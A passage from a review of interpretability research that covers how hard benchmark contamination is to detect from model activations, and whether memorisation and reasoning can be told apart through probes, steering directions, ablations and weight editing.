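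The cause was the placebo baseline, which depends on how the reference questions are divided. The original calculation treated the baseline as exact, but when Braun divided the questions in eight different ways, the baseline varied more than the result did under shuffled labels. Allowing for this variation raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Braun concluded that it remains open whether language models contain a direction for familiarity that a linear probe can read.

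These failures to find a signal don't show that none exists. The probe was linear and read only the activations from before the answer. Since the weights add up to zero, a signal that was about equally strong in most layers would largely cancel out. The simulations suggest that the test can usually detect a rise of one or two points in accuracy across the layers, but nobody knows how many repetitions of a question would produce a rise that large.

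The results also seem to conflict with the alias experiments by Krasheninnikov's team, who found a clear familiarity signal using randomly assigned groups. But that signal came from made-up names that the model had seen repeatedly in recent training. It was much weaker for particular questions, which contamination detectors are meant to identify.

### A conflicting result

Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) report much greater success in *Neural Breadcrumbs*. Their method, memTrace, collects a wide range of measurements as a model processes a passage, including how confident each layer's next-token prediction is, how narrowly attention is focused, and how much the activations change between layers. For a Pythia model with a billion weights, it collects 2,085 measurements per passage. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns to separate training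 passages from others. Its average AUROC was 0.85.

Some of the test sets, including WikiMIA, compare texts from different periods. But the most interesting results come from the Pile, where Makhija and colleagues compared 1,000 training passages with 1,000 held-back ones from each of several sources. On Wikipedia articles, memTrace scored 0.87 using the Pythia model with 410 million weights. Braun found nothing with the same model and source.

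The methods differ enough that both results could be right. memTrace uses attention as well as the residual stream, examines every token in the passage, and can combine measurements in ways that a linear probe can't. It also tests for any difference between the two sets, whereas Braun's method tests only for a change across the layers.

Braun confirmed that a text classifier could not separate the seen passages from the held-back ones, while Makhija and colleagues report no such check. Their passages came from a benchmark that had removed held-back passages that shared too much wording with the training data. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it could also leave the held-back passages less typical of their source. When Makhija and colleagues used a version with stricter filtering, memTrace's AUROC on GitHub code rose from 0.73 to 0.84 in the billion-weight model. They attribute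 the rise to a sharper boundary between seen and unseen text, but the filtering might also have made the two sets easier to tell apart by their wording.

The memTrace results for LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta, make the second explanation more likely. The model's published list of training sources does not include the Pile's collections of Hacker News discussions or PubMed Central papers. Its training data may have included some of the same text from the web, but there is no obvious reason why it would have included the Pile's training passages more often than the held-back ones. Yet memTrace scored 0.85 on Hacker News and 0.80 on PubMed Central with this model. Those scores probably reflect some other difference between the Pile's training passages and the held-back ones, and the same difference could account for at least part of memTrace's success with Pythia.

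On Wikipedia, memTrace's AUROC rose from 0.65 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.89 in the largest, as we might expect if larger models remember more. But larger models also represent differences in style and topic more richly, which could also explain the increase. Running a text classifier on the same passages would help distinguish between these explanations.

Even if memTrace does detect exposure, it seems to depend on exact wording. The benchmark that supplied the Pile passages also includes versions in which BERT replaced about 15% of the words. Without retraining on these versions, the classifier recognised only 14.6% of the altered Wikipedia training passages for the billion-weight Pythia model. It would therefore probably miss many reworded test questions.

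### How many questions an audit needs

A weak detector can still be useful, because an auditor usually wants to know about a whole benchmark and can average over many questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how many are needed. They tested likelihood scores, but their calculation applies to any score, including one from a probe. It starts with the detector's efficacy:

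e = |average score of seen questions − average score of unseen questions| / standard deviation of unseen questions

If a fraction α of the benchmark was in the training data, an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the contamination needs roughly

m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

questions. Suppose e is 0.5, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64 if both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the model saw every question, 25 are enough. If it saw a fifth of them, the auditor needs about 620, and if it saw a tenth, about 2,500. Halving the contaminated fraction always quadruples the number of questions.

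Liu's team measured an AUROC of 0.54 on medical questions, which gives an e of about 0.14 under the same assumption about bell curves. By the same formula, the auditor would need about 310 questions if the model had seen the whole benchmark, but about 7,700 if it had seen a fifth of it, which is more than many benchmarks contain.

These figures are probably too low. Shihab and colleagues tested the formula by dividing collections of text at random, training models on one half and running audits. In all nine cases where a text classifier could not separate the halves, the recommended number of questions was too small. The audits succeeded between 1% and 74% of the time instead of 80%. The formula relies on an approximation that seems to become inaccurate for small samples, although the team did not isolate the cause.

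Simulating the whole audit in advance, on questions known to be in or out of the training data, gave better results than the formula. In eight of the nine cases, the simulation gave between one and two times the number of questions needed, and the audits succeeded 78.5% to 92% of the time. In the ninth, the simulation found no number of questions that would be enough, while the formula had given 22.

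The effect of contamination on the likelihood score also depends on its form. Shihab and colleagues took 200 questions from a reading-comprehension benchmark and added four copies of each to the data for further training a small Pythia model. They compared this model with a copy that had received the same training without the questions. On the same scale as e, the average effect was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with their words shuffled. When the training data contained only the answers, the effect was −0.01, so the likelihood score did not detect the contamination. The amount of added text differed between conditions, so these figures give only a rough ranking.

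An audit that finds no contamination is informative only if the auditor can say what contamination it would have detected. Later training can weaken the traces that contamination leaves, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*.

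## Do activations separate questions that need reasoning from questions that need a fact?

It is hard to tell from a model's activations whether it was trained on a particular test question, but much easier to tell whether it is answering a mathematics problem or a question about a capital city. Several teams have compared activations on these two kinds of question, hoping to learn how reasoning differs from recall inside a model. Whether they succeeded depends largely on how they labelled their examples.

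### How a model retrieves a fact

A model that reads "Michael Jordan plays" will probably continue with "basketball". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives a simplified account of how this happens. Attention first copies information about "Michael" to the token "Jordan". An MLP detects the combination and activates a feature for the player. The MLP's weights link this feature to others, such as "plays basketball", and add them to the residual stream. If the player feature has strength 2 and its link to "plays basketball" has weight 1.5, the MLP adds 3 units of "plays basketball". Attention then carries this information to the last token, where the model predicts the next word.

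Real models spread this work over many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what individual neurons add to a model's output. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" when the answer is either the Gospel writer or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Shone and Dunlap conclude that models recall facts through several interpretable paths.

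Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced the paths that factual retrieval takes through the layers of two models with about 8 billion weights each. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they passed the activations for her name through only a few chosen layers and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it did not need the skipped layers. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one alternative path, which was longer and ran deeper into the network. Disabling one path may therefore leave the fact available through another.

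Beckmann also questions whether a sharp line can be drawn between recall and computation. An MLP's matrix multiplication can be described as retrieving stored information when a feature is active or as combining many input features into a new one, and the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Beckmann suggests checking whether one input dominates by dividing the largest weight into an output feature by the sum of all its input weights, ignoring signs. Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.9, which looks like retrieval, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4, which looks more like combination. Beckmann has not tried this on a trained model.

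### A direction for reasoning

Hong and colleagues looked for the difference in the residual stream at the last token of the question, just before the model starts to answer. At each layer, they computed

r = (average activation on reasoning questions) − (average activation on memory questions)

The reasoning questions came from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and its multilingual version, MGSM. The memory questions came from PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things, and from the humanities part of C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exams. Further questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning), and questions scoring above 0.5 counted as reasoning.

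To see where a new question falls, we project its activation h onto the direction:

projection = h · r / |r|

Suppose the reasoning questions have an average activation of (6, 5) and the memory questions (2, 2). Then r is (4, 3), its length is 5, and an activation's projection onto r is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The averages have projections of 7.8 and 2.8, and the midpoint is 5.3. A question with an activation of (5, 5) has a projection of 7.0, so it falls on the reasoning side. One with an activation of (4, 3.5) falls exactly on the midpoint.

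The team tested four model families, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. In both the base and instruction-tuned versions, activations for reasoning questions mostly pointed along the direction and activations for memory questions mostly pointed against it, especially in the middle layers. On MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between the activations' projection onto the direction and GPT-4o's score was 0.840 for Llama 3 and 0.752 for Mistral. In three of the four families, the pattern across layers was similar before and after instruction tuning, so the direction probably forms during the original training.

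Programming problems from two benchmarks fell near the boundary. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that programming needs both memory and reasoning. But the problems might also fall there because code resembles neither mathematics problems nor factual questions.

### What the labels describe

These labels describe the type of question, not how the model answered it. A model can recall the answer to a simple sum, and an unfamiliar legal question might need careful argument but no calculation.

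The instructions to GPT-4o make this problem worse. Under them, GPT-4o adds 0.5 to a question's score if it contains numbers and 0.3 for each calculation, and subtracts 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. "What is 7 × 8?" would therefore score 0.8 unless GPT-4o subtracted the 0.4. The instructions also include a legal question that needs several steps of reasoning but should score only 0.35, which puts it in the memory group. The correlation of 0.840 may arise partly because the direction detects numbers and calculations.

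Hong and colleagues reply that the same direction separates the groups across languages, subjects and question formats, so it can't just reflect particular words. This rules out some simple shortcuts, but the direction could still reflect numbers or calculation, because mathematics problems contain numbers in every language and the instructions given to GPT-4o favoured calculation in every subject.

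Many questions also involve both kinds of processing. The capital of the state that contains Dallas is a fact, but a model may have to identify Texas before it can recall Austin. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small sets of neurons that represent this kind of intermediate step. Written reasoning can also help models recall facts. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), the reasoning that models write before answering factual questions lists possible answers and related facts more often than it contains a chain of deductions, which is rare. Supplying such facts helped Gemini-2.5-Flash even with its reasoning switched off.

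Simple arithmetic is hard to classify for another reason. In the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov (2025) described how language models do sums using a "bag of heuristics", a set of partial rules somewhere between memorising the answers and applying a general method. If that is right, some sums fit neither the reasoning group nor the fact group.

### Adding and removing the direction

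Hong and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects a model's answers. They added a multiple of r to the activations at every token of the question:

h′ = h + αr

In the two-number example, setting α to 0.5 moves the borderline question from (4, 3.5) to (6, 5), the average for reasoning questions. A negative α moves it towards the memory questions. The team used a positive α for the reasoning datasets and a negative one for the memory datasets, and chose its size using separate validation questions. The table shows the gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

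| Base model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | C-Eval humanities | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons and never fell, so the direction seems to influence the models. But the researchers chose the sign of α from the type of question, which always pushed a question's activations further towards the average of its own group. A direction that meant "this is a mathematics problem" could produce the same gains by making the model treat such problems more as mathematics, so the results don't show that any model switched from recalling an answer to computing it.

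The largest gains were on MMLU-Pro, where the models chose from up to ten options. Base models sometimes fail to answer in the expected form, so the intervention might also have helped them follow the format.

Another of their experiments is more informative because it varied α in both directions on the same questions. It compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which makes 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing numbers and other details. Adding the direction raised accuracy on both. Removing some of it lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a small reduction helped slightly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could use memory for the original problems, but not for the new versions.

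That explanation is reasonable, and this experiment is the closest the study comes to testing how the models reached their answers. But the new versions might be harder, so almost any disturbance could lower accuracy more on them than on the originals. The team reports no comparison with random directions of the same size. It would also help to know whether weakening the direction made the models give the original problem's answer more often, which would be a more specific sign of recall than a fall in accuracy.

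The team also collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 got wrong and whose projection disagreed with GPT-4o's label. One was about how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. GPT-4o had labelled it a memory question, but Llama 3's activation fell on the reasoning side. Llama 3 reasoned incorrectly to a quarter of the original speed. After the team moved the activation to the memory side, the model correctly answered that the speed stays the same.

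Across all 184 questions, this kind of correction raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. This result looks better than it is, because accuracy could not fall below 0% and guessing among ten options would get about 10% right.

### Words, length and a moving direction

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much of the separation could come from the text of the questions. The study used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Nabi first compared competition mathematics problems with PopQA questions, and found that their length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.994. To reduce this problem, Nabi added GSM8K and a trivia collection, then selected 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions with similar distributions of length. The results on questions held out of training were:

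| What the classifier used | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Words in the question | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| One direction in the activations | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| All 1,024 numbers in the activation | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| All 1,024 numbers, with shuffled labels | 48.8% | 0.48 |

One direction worked as well as the full activation, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding. But a classifier that used only the words, giving more weight to those that appear in few questions, did almost as well. On 400 questions, it made about 16 mistakes and the direction made about one. The control with shuffled labels can't rule out vocabulary as the explanation, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the words.

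Nabi therefore claims only that the direction separates these groups of questions and avoids calling the factual group "memorisation". The activations might contain information about reasoning that the words don't, but this dataset leaves too little room for improvement to show it. A better test would use questions that a word classifier can't separate.

Nabi also checked whether the direction stays the same after further training. This matters because DiRL, a method proposed by another team, finds such a direction once and uses it throughout reinforcement learning. Nabi compared the original model with a public version trained on GSM8K using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average.

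The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers (1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles). It was lowest in the middle of the network, at about 0.17. A newly fitted direction still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, so the distinction remained readable even though the direction had changed.

The old and new directions were still much more alike than two random directions, which in a space with 1,024 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero. Two directions can also separate the same groups without being identical. Within the original model, the difference between the averages and the direction learned by a probe had a mean cosine of only 0.85, although both separated the groups almost perfectly.

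The old direction might still separate most questions in the new model, because at a cosine of 0.453 the new model's two group averages differ along it by 45% of the distance between them. Nabi does not report testing the old direction on the new model's activations. The change also wasn't confined to the difference between reasoning and facts, since the two models' activations for the same questions had an average cosine of only 0.49 at the last layer.

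A study of one small model is enough to show that a direction may move and should be checked after training, but not how often this happens in other models. It also can't show which part of the training caused the move, since Nabi did not train the second version. The word classifier result is more general because it depends on the questions rather than the model, so anyone who compares the same questions in a much larger model will face the same problem. Hong and colleagues also used GSM8K and PopQA, so words probably predict many of their labels too.

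### Disabling parts of a model

If recall and reasoning depend on different parts of a model, disabling one part should harm recall more than reasoning, and disabling another should do the reverse. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

They used 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad. In one example, the solver sees a few sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with their English translations, and has to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. The model probably saw little Chickasaw in training, so this question would be hard to answer from memory.

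The team also generated pairs of questions from the same facts. A recall question might be "What is the capital of France?" For the matching reasoning question, the team told the model that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. But a model can answer the second question without reasoning, by remembering that Paris is in Europe or by copying the only continent in the prompt.

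Fartale and colleagues identified layers, attention heads (the units that make up an attention component) and MLP neurons that responded differently to recall and reasoning questions. Disabling the parts associated with recall lowered accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the parts associated with reasoning lowered accuracy by 3% on recall questions and 14% on reasoning questions. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered accuracy by 2% on both.

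This is better evidence than a probe could provide, because general damage to the model would not explain why each ablation mainly affected one group. But with 30 questions in each group, a drop of 14 or 15 percentage points is only four or five questions. The team also seems to have tested the ablations on the same questions it used to choose which parts to disable.

About 74% of the attention heads and a third of the MLP neurons responded differently to the two groups. We would expect similarly widespread differences between any two sets of text with different content and format. The ablations could therefore have disabled parts of the model that handle grammar puzzles or country names, for example, rather than reasoning or recall in general.

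Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly support recall and later layers reasoning, but their cross-validation links reasoning to layers 1, 2 and 18, and recall to 15 layers between 3 and 25. Their abstract also reports a consistent pattern across three model families, but the experiments they describe use only the Qwen model, and they list Llama and Mistral as future work.

### Labelling the answer instead of the question

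Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained models so that a memorised answer to a question would differ from a computed one. This let them tell from the output which kind of answer the model had given, without comparing different types of question.

In one task, the model read a short list of statements and answered a question about them. For example, it might read that Rose is an eagle, Rose is crimson and Vicky is an eagle, and then have to say what colour Vicky is. The statements imply "crimson", but during training the model might have learned to associate Vicky with "red". An answer of "crimson" counted as generalisation and "red" as memorisation.

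The other task was to add four numbers. For ten pairs of numbers, such as 91 and 497, the team trained the model to produce an arbitrary code whenever the pair came last. They then combined these pairs with new numbers. If the model gave the code, it had memorised the response to the pair, and if it gave the correct sum, it had generalised.

The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, stopping when each model showed both behaviours. They looked for pairs of almost identical inputs that produced different behaviour. In the colour task, they changed the order of the statements. In the addition task, they swapped the first two numbers, which changes neither the sum nor the memorised pair. If 21 + 285 + 91 + 497 produced the code but 285 + 21 + 91 + 497 produced the correct sum, they recorded the model's activations for both. They collected 6,500 to 80,000 such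 pairs for each model and task.

This design comes much closer to labelling the process. Both inputs in a pair ask the same question, with the same words or numbers, and both contain the memorised material, so a classifier can't separate them by detecting mathematics, and detecting general familiarity shouldn't help much either. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer, and accuracy rose substantially in the deeper layers.

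The classifiers may still have detected the answer rather than the process that produced it. The team recorded the activations after the model had read the whole input, just before it responded. In the addition task, memorised responses were always codes and computed ones were numbers, so a classifier could succeed by predicting which kind of token would come next. The rise in accuracy towards the output fits this explanation. This is less of a problem in the colour task, where both kinds of answer are colours.

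The team then tried to switch the behaviour. They chose the 5% or 10% of neurons most strongly associated with it and shifted each one in proportion to the average difference between the two behaviours. As a control, they applied the same shifts to randomly chosen neurons. The table shows how often the model produced the other behaviour:

| Model and task | Memorised to computed: chosen neurons | Memorised to computed: random neurons | Computed to memorised: chosen neurons | Computed to memorised: random neurons |
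|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | 83.7% | 8.4% | 35.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-2, addition | 70.3% | 6.3% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, colours | 65.9% | 73.2% | 50.9% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2, addition | 92.3% | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |

The chosen neurons were far more effective than random ones in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, the Llama model's colour task, random neurons did slightly better at moving the model from memorised to computed answers. Almost any disturbance of this size may have been enough to break the memorised association there. In the Llama model's addition task, the random shifts always produced an answer that was neither the code nor the correct sum, which makes the success of the chosen neurons more impressive.

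Huang and colleagues conclude that memorised behaviour is more fragile than generalisation, but the GPT-2 results support only a modest difference. In the colour task, random shifts left 86.8% of memorised answers unchanged, compared with 95.2% of computed ones.

The neurons still switched the model's answers after the team fine-tuned the Llama model again with a different random seed, with success rates between 55% and 77%. They worked less well on a different task. Neurons chosen from the colour task switched addition answers towards the correct sum only 15.4% of the time and towards the code 9.3% of the time. Neurons chosen from addition did better on colours, at 65.9% and 22.8% respectively. But the 65.9% is hard to interpret because random neurons had reached 73.2% in the earlier experiment. The transfer test used a different random control, which left the model unable to give either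 answer. These results show little sign of a general switch between recall and computation.

This design would be difficult to apply to an ordinary benchmark. The team deliberately stopped training at a point where a trivial change could make the models give either of two responses. The labels also depend on the memorised answer being wrong. When a commercial model recalls the right answer to a test question, it gives the same output as it would by computing the answer. Even a memorised output doesn't prove that the model failed to compute the correct answer internally.

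## Does a model that recalls an answer still compute it?

Many attempts to detect recall assume that a model switches between retrieving an answer and working it out, so that evidence of one counts against the other. Hong and colleagues' single direction for reasoning and memory fits this assumption, and Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* when they ask what triggers a "mode switch" from reasoning to memorisation. The assumption also has roots in classical learning theory. According to *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), theorists have long tended to treat memorisation and generalisation as competing.

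A single model can both recall answers and compute them. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), models trained on logic puzzles memorised them and struggled with slight variations, yet the same training consistently improved their generalisation. But a model with both abilities might use only one on any given question, so we have to look at what happens inside it.

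### Sums with deliberately wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on data with deliberate mistakes. In one task, the model added two four-digit numbers. It trained on 40,000 sums, and in the main experiment 5% of them had random wrong answers. For example, the true answer to 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the training data gave 7143. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the matching digit of the true answer, so the model could only produce the wrong answer by memorising it.

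The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers. By training step 4,000, it gave the true answer to almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000, it began to give the memorised answers instead. By the end of training, it gave nearly all the wrong answers it had memorised and also solved nearly all of a separate set of new sums.

Du and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might skip the addition for 3012 + 2473 and retrieve 7143, as the switching account predicts, or it might add the numbers and then override the result. In the first case, the true answer should not be readable from the activations.

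The team used the logit lens to read the first digit of the answer at the "=" token. At layer 2, the third of the model's four layers, the true digit (5 in this example) ranked highest for about half of the mislabelled sums, and the memorised digit (7) for about a tenth. By layer 3, the final layer, the memorised digit ranked highest for almost all of them.

The model may not have finished the addition at layer 2. Adding only the thousands digits and ignoring any carry would also give the right first digit about half the time. But even a partial sum is hard to explain if the model skips addition on these inputs.

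Another test showed that the model could still finish the sum. When the team supplied the correct first digit, as in "3012+2473=5", the model almost always completed the true answer. The same sequence of true and then memorised digits appeared when the team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much larger model, on the task from scratch.

### Memorised answers that depend on the computation

The model might compute the true answer and retrieve the false one by separate routes. Du and colleagues tested this with a second task, using invented facts about people. For example, the training data might state that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Answering "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" then takes two steps, from Adam to Drew and from Drew to Helen. For a small share of the questions, the training data gave a random wrong person as the answer.

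A model that had memorised the wrong answer would not need to identify Drew, the intermediate person. To test whether it did so anyway, the team removed the information about that person from the residual stream. They trained a probe to read the person's identity, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time.

Removing the intermediate person made the model less likely to give the memorised wrong answers, especially at layer 2. The effect was smaller than for correct answers to new questions, but still substantial. The model therefore seems to have used part of the reasoning process to retrieve an answer that contradicted that reasoning.

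Du and colleagues also compared the circuits for correct and memorised answers. A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on a task. The circuits overlapped heavily, and the one for correct answers often lay entirely within the one for memorised answers. The overlap is weaker evidence for the addition model, because its memorisation circuit included so many connections that it would probably overlap with almost any other circuit.

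The model also seems to have spread its memory of each wrong answer across several parts of the input and the intermediate results. In the relation task, disabling the attention heads that carried the names and relations badly damaged correct answers but had a milder effect on memorised ones, whereas a look-up table should fail if any part of the key is missing.

### Outlier heuristics

In the addition model, the team traced memorisation to individual neurons. Each neuron tends to respond to sums within certain ranges, so it works as a rough rule, or heuristic, about the answer. To see how memorisation changed these heuristics, the team compared the finished model with a copy saved before it memorised the wrong answers.

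One neuron responded strongly when the answer was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The true answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, which falls in the second range, and before memorisation the neuron's activation for this sum was 2.07. The training data gave the wrong answer, 6108. In the finished model, the neuron's response to most other sums had changed little, but its activation for this one had dropped to 0.18, which helped the model output 6108.

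Du and colleagues call these exceptions outlier heuristics. Each one changes the model's response to a particular sum but leaves the general pattern mostly intact, which helps explain how a model can memorise thousands of wrong answers and still add correctly. When the team replaced MLP activations in the higher layers with those from the earlier copy, the model lost much of its ability to give the memorised answers but still solved the new sums.

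### Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

Du and colleagues' models had mostly correct training data. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied image classifiers, some of which were trained on mostly wrong labels. These networks learned the wrong labels and did badly on new images, but their hidden layers still contained information that could separate the true categories.

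Ketha and Ramaswamy built a probe called the minimum angle subspace classifier, or MASC. For each label, it collects one layer's activations for all the training images with that label and finds the main directions in which they lie. It then assigns a new image to the label whose directions make the smallest angle with the image's activation. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the activations for images labelled "shirt" lie along (1, 0) while those for images labelled "shoe" lie along (0, 1). An activation of (4, 3) is 37° from the first direction and 53° from the second, so the probe labels the image "shirt".

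In one set of tests, the probe used only the networks' own training labels, about 72% of which were wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits classified 34% of new images correctly, while the probe reached over 80% using activations from the network's later layers. On pictures of clothing, another network scored 25% and the probe about 75%.

Part of this success may come from the probe itself. With ten digits and 72% of labels wrong at random, about 28% of the images labelled "7" are sevens, while each other digit makes up about 8%. A probe that summarises the whole group can pick out the most common digit, even though the network has learned to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones.

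*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports results that support this concern. MASC scored well above chance on untrained networks with random weights. When many labels were wrong, MASC did better on some early layers of an untrained ResNet-18, a more modern image network, than the network itself did at any point during training. But the earlier study found that MASC often worked better on a trained network's later layers than on the original images, so the network's processing did help.

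In the 2026 study, Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried to restore the network's hidden ability. They built a simpler, linear probe with one direction per category, then replaced the weights in the network's final step with those directions. In many cases, this raised accuracy on new images without further training. ResNet-18 was again an exception, and the change lowered its accuracy at low levels of label corruption.

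The improvement shows that the last layer contained useful information that the original output step did not use. It doesn't show that the network had worked out the right label and then overridden it, because the new weights supplied a step the network lacked. Du and colleagues' evidence is more direct, since the logit lens uses the model's own output step.

### Removing memorisation from the weights

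In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the company Goodfire looked for the difference between memorised and general abilities in a model's weights. They measured loss curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises as its weights move in a given direction, and averaged it over a large sample of text.

Averaging matters because a memorised passage may depend heavily on weights that hardly matter for anything else. Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 1 for each of 100 passages, so its average is 1. Another has a curvature of 20 for one memorised passage and zero for the other 99, so its average is only 0.2. Directions with low average curvature are therefore a good place to look for memorised material.

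To find these directions, the team split each weight matrix W into components:

W = sum of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ over all pairs i, j

average curvature of component i, j ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

Each component reads from a direction v in the incoming activations and writes to a direction u in the output, with strength C. μ measures how strongly ordinary text activates v, and λ measures how sensitive the model's error is to changes along u. In the MLPs of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

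The edited model recited only 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages exactly, down from 99.9%. It also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
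| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to mathematics is more surprising than damage to factual recall, which we might expect. In one problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model, including the final sum 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260.

This could mean that the model had memorised its arithmetic, or that precise calculation needs specialised components that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their method finds components that matter little for most text, whether those components store a passage or carry out an unusual calculation. Accuracy on factual questions followed a similar pattern, falling by 78% for companies' chief executives but hardly changing for more common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city.

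A good score on logic problems doesn't guarantee good reasoning, either. Merullo and colleagues present one answer as an improvement because the edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as False. But in its working, the model wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as True.

The team also edited an image classifier trained on data in which 10% of the images had random labels, and this result is easier to interpret. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of the mislabelled images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the wrong label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, although its training data had never included the true labels for those images. Its accuracy on new images was 71.7%, so it classified the mislabelled images almost as well as new ones once the edit had suppressed the memorised answers.

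### What a detector can infer

These experiments show that finding a computation inside a model does not establish that the model's answer came from it. A detector could easily confuse the two. Suppose a probe reads the digit 5 from the addition model's activations while the model processes 3012 + 2473. The probe has found a real computation, but the model still outputs 7143.

The model solves nearly all new sums, so it can add even if a detector correctly shows that it recalled 7143. The same was true of the adults who learned one of Delazer and colleagues' invented operations by rule.

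Interventions can help show where an answer came from, but they may not identify a single source. The memorised answers in the relation task depended partly on the intermediate person, so labelling them as purely recalled would be misleading.

A model could still prepare both answers and use a direction, such as the one Hong and colleagues found, to control which one reaches the output. Huang and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence on whether a model that outputs a memorised answer has usually computed one too. In their Llama model, random disturbances often turned memorised answers into computed ones in the colour task but never in the addition task.

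### Larger models and right answers

Most of the evidence against a simple switch comes from small models that memorised wrong answers. Commercial models are much larger, and people usually worry that they have memorised correct answers.

The experiments work because the memorised answers are wrong, so their digits differ from the computed ones. If a model had memorised the correct answer to 3012 + 2473, which is 5485, the logit lens would show a 5 whether the model was adding or recalling. Training on right answers may also change what the model learns. The model has to override its addition to output the wrong answer, 7143, but not to output 5485. It might therefore not need to store the right answer separately, or it might retrieve that answer and never finish the calculation.

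The order of learning may differ too. Du and colleagues' models learned the rule before they memorised the exceptions, but in grokking, a network generalises only long after it has memorised its training data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that the Pythia models did much of their memorisation of training text while they were still learning basic grammar, or even earlier.

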